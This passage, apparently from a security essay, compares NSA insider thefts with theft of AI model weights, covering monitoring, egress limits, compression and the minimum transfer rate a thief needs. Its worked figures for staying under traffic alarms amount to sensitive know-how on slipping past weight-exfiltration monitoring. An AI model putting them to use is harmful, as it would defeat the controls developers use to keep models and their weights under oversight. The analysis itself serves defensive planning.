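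The argument shows that high stakes, vetted staff and strict rules are not enough to ensure detection, but not that a theft of weights would probably succeed. Two known failures give no detection rate for the NSA, and the known company cases give none for AI developers. The two men's methods would also only partly work for weights. Martin took much of his material on paper, but at the prosecutors' rate of 10,000 pages per gigabyte, a one-terabyte model would fill 10 million pages, or about 4,000 bankers' boxes. A thief would therefore have to take weights digitally, and a company can monitor digital routes more easily than printouts.

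The NSA's record-keeping is a more worrying precedent than its failure to catch Martin and Pho. The agency told Congress that it had completed most of its reforms, although it could not document some of the results. A company can likewise believe it knows how many copies of its weights exist and who can access them when it does not.

### Documents need readers and weights do not

The NSA had to let thousands of employees open documents, because intelligence is useful only if people read it. Whenever someone opened or printed a document, it looked much like the first step of a theft. But nobody needs to read the trillion numbers that make up a model's weights, so a company can forbid employees to open them without making the model less useful, and can then treat every exception as suspicious.

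This is the best reason for optimism, but companies may not do everything it describes. RAND noted that many existing ways of working, including popular software for finding faults in a model and studying how it works internally, give researchers full access to the weights. The experts disagreed about how many people should have access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unrealistic.

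Machines also routinely copy weights to the data centres that serve customers. A complete set of weights crossing a network may therefore be a theft or an ordinary update. The company can tell the two apart if it has an accurate list of approved copies and destinations. If the list is out of date, the company is in much the same position as the NSA was with its data transfer agents. A customer or partner who holds a copy must keep an equally accurate list, as Mistral's leak showed. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including audit logs and checks against insiders.

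### Part of a model is worth less than part of an archive

A single classified page can reveal an agent's name or an operation's target. Even a small part of what Martin and Pho took could therefore have been dangerous, and perfect detection after the first gigabyte might have come too late. A thief with 1 percent of a model's weights, by contrast, probably has very little, though RAND thought it unclear whether that much was useful enough to need protection.

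This gives the defender more time. If someone takes 33 gigabytes a day from a one-terabyte model and the company notices after a week, it can stop the theft before a quarter of the weights have been taken. Rogers, the NSA's director, did not have this advantage with Pho, because each exposed tool was complete in itself.

But the thief may not need the whole terabyte. Many large models consist of partly separate sections, known as experts, and use only some of them for each piece of text. RAND warned that a quarter of such a model's weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Compression also reduces the amount of data a thief must transfer, as *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* argues. RAND therefore advised companies to assume that the amount worth stealing is at most a tenth of the model's stored size.

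For a one-terabyte model, that leaves 100 gigabytes. At Martin's illustrative rate of 10 gigabytes a day, a thief would need 10 working days instead of 100. Spread over 30 days on a network, the theft would use about 0.3 megabits per second and add around 1 percent to daily traffic of 300 gigabytes. The model's size still helps defenders notice the theft, but much less than a calculation with the full terabyte suggests, and a company that bases its alarm thresholds on that figure will set them too high.

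### Weights lose value while a thief waits

Martin could spend 20 years taking documents because many of them stayed sensitive. A stolen model keeps working indefinitely, but better ones soon appear, some of them free, so a thief who takes too long will end up with a model no better than those anybody can download. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that, according to researchers, China's downloadable models were narrowing the gap with American ones.

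This affects detection because it sets a minimum speed for a theft:

minimum rate = amount worth stealing ÷ time before it loses its value

If a model keeps its lead for a year, a thief who needs the full terabyte within that time must take at least 2.7 gigabytes a day. One who needs only 100 gigabytes must take about 270 megabytes a day. Under RAND's suggested SL4 limit of 137 megabytes a day, even the smaller theft would take two years. An egress limit can therefore work without making theft impossible, as long as the theft takes longer than the model keeps its lead.

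The one-year transfer time is only an assumption, and 270 megabytes a day is a small amount to detect. Ding's uploads from Google totalled roughly 1.4 gigabytes, about five days' worth at that rate, and Google missed them for more than a year. But those were documents an engineer handled in his ordinary work, and weights leaving a locked-down server should be easier to recognise.

The difference from government secrets is also smaller than it first appears, because some of those secrets expire quickly too. A hacking tool can become useless once its targets install an update, and the gaps in military capabilities described in Martin's 2016 documents may since have closed. Conversely, a model that can help someone build a weapon can still do so after a better model comes out, so a thief with that purpose may have a much later deadline than a commercial rival.

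The deadline also wouldn't constrain someone with a portable drive, who could copy the whole terabyte in about half an hour. Egress limits would not apply to that copy, so the company would have to rely on sealed ports, searches at the door and a log that somebody checks the same day.
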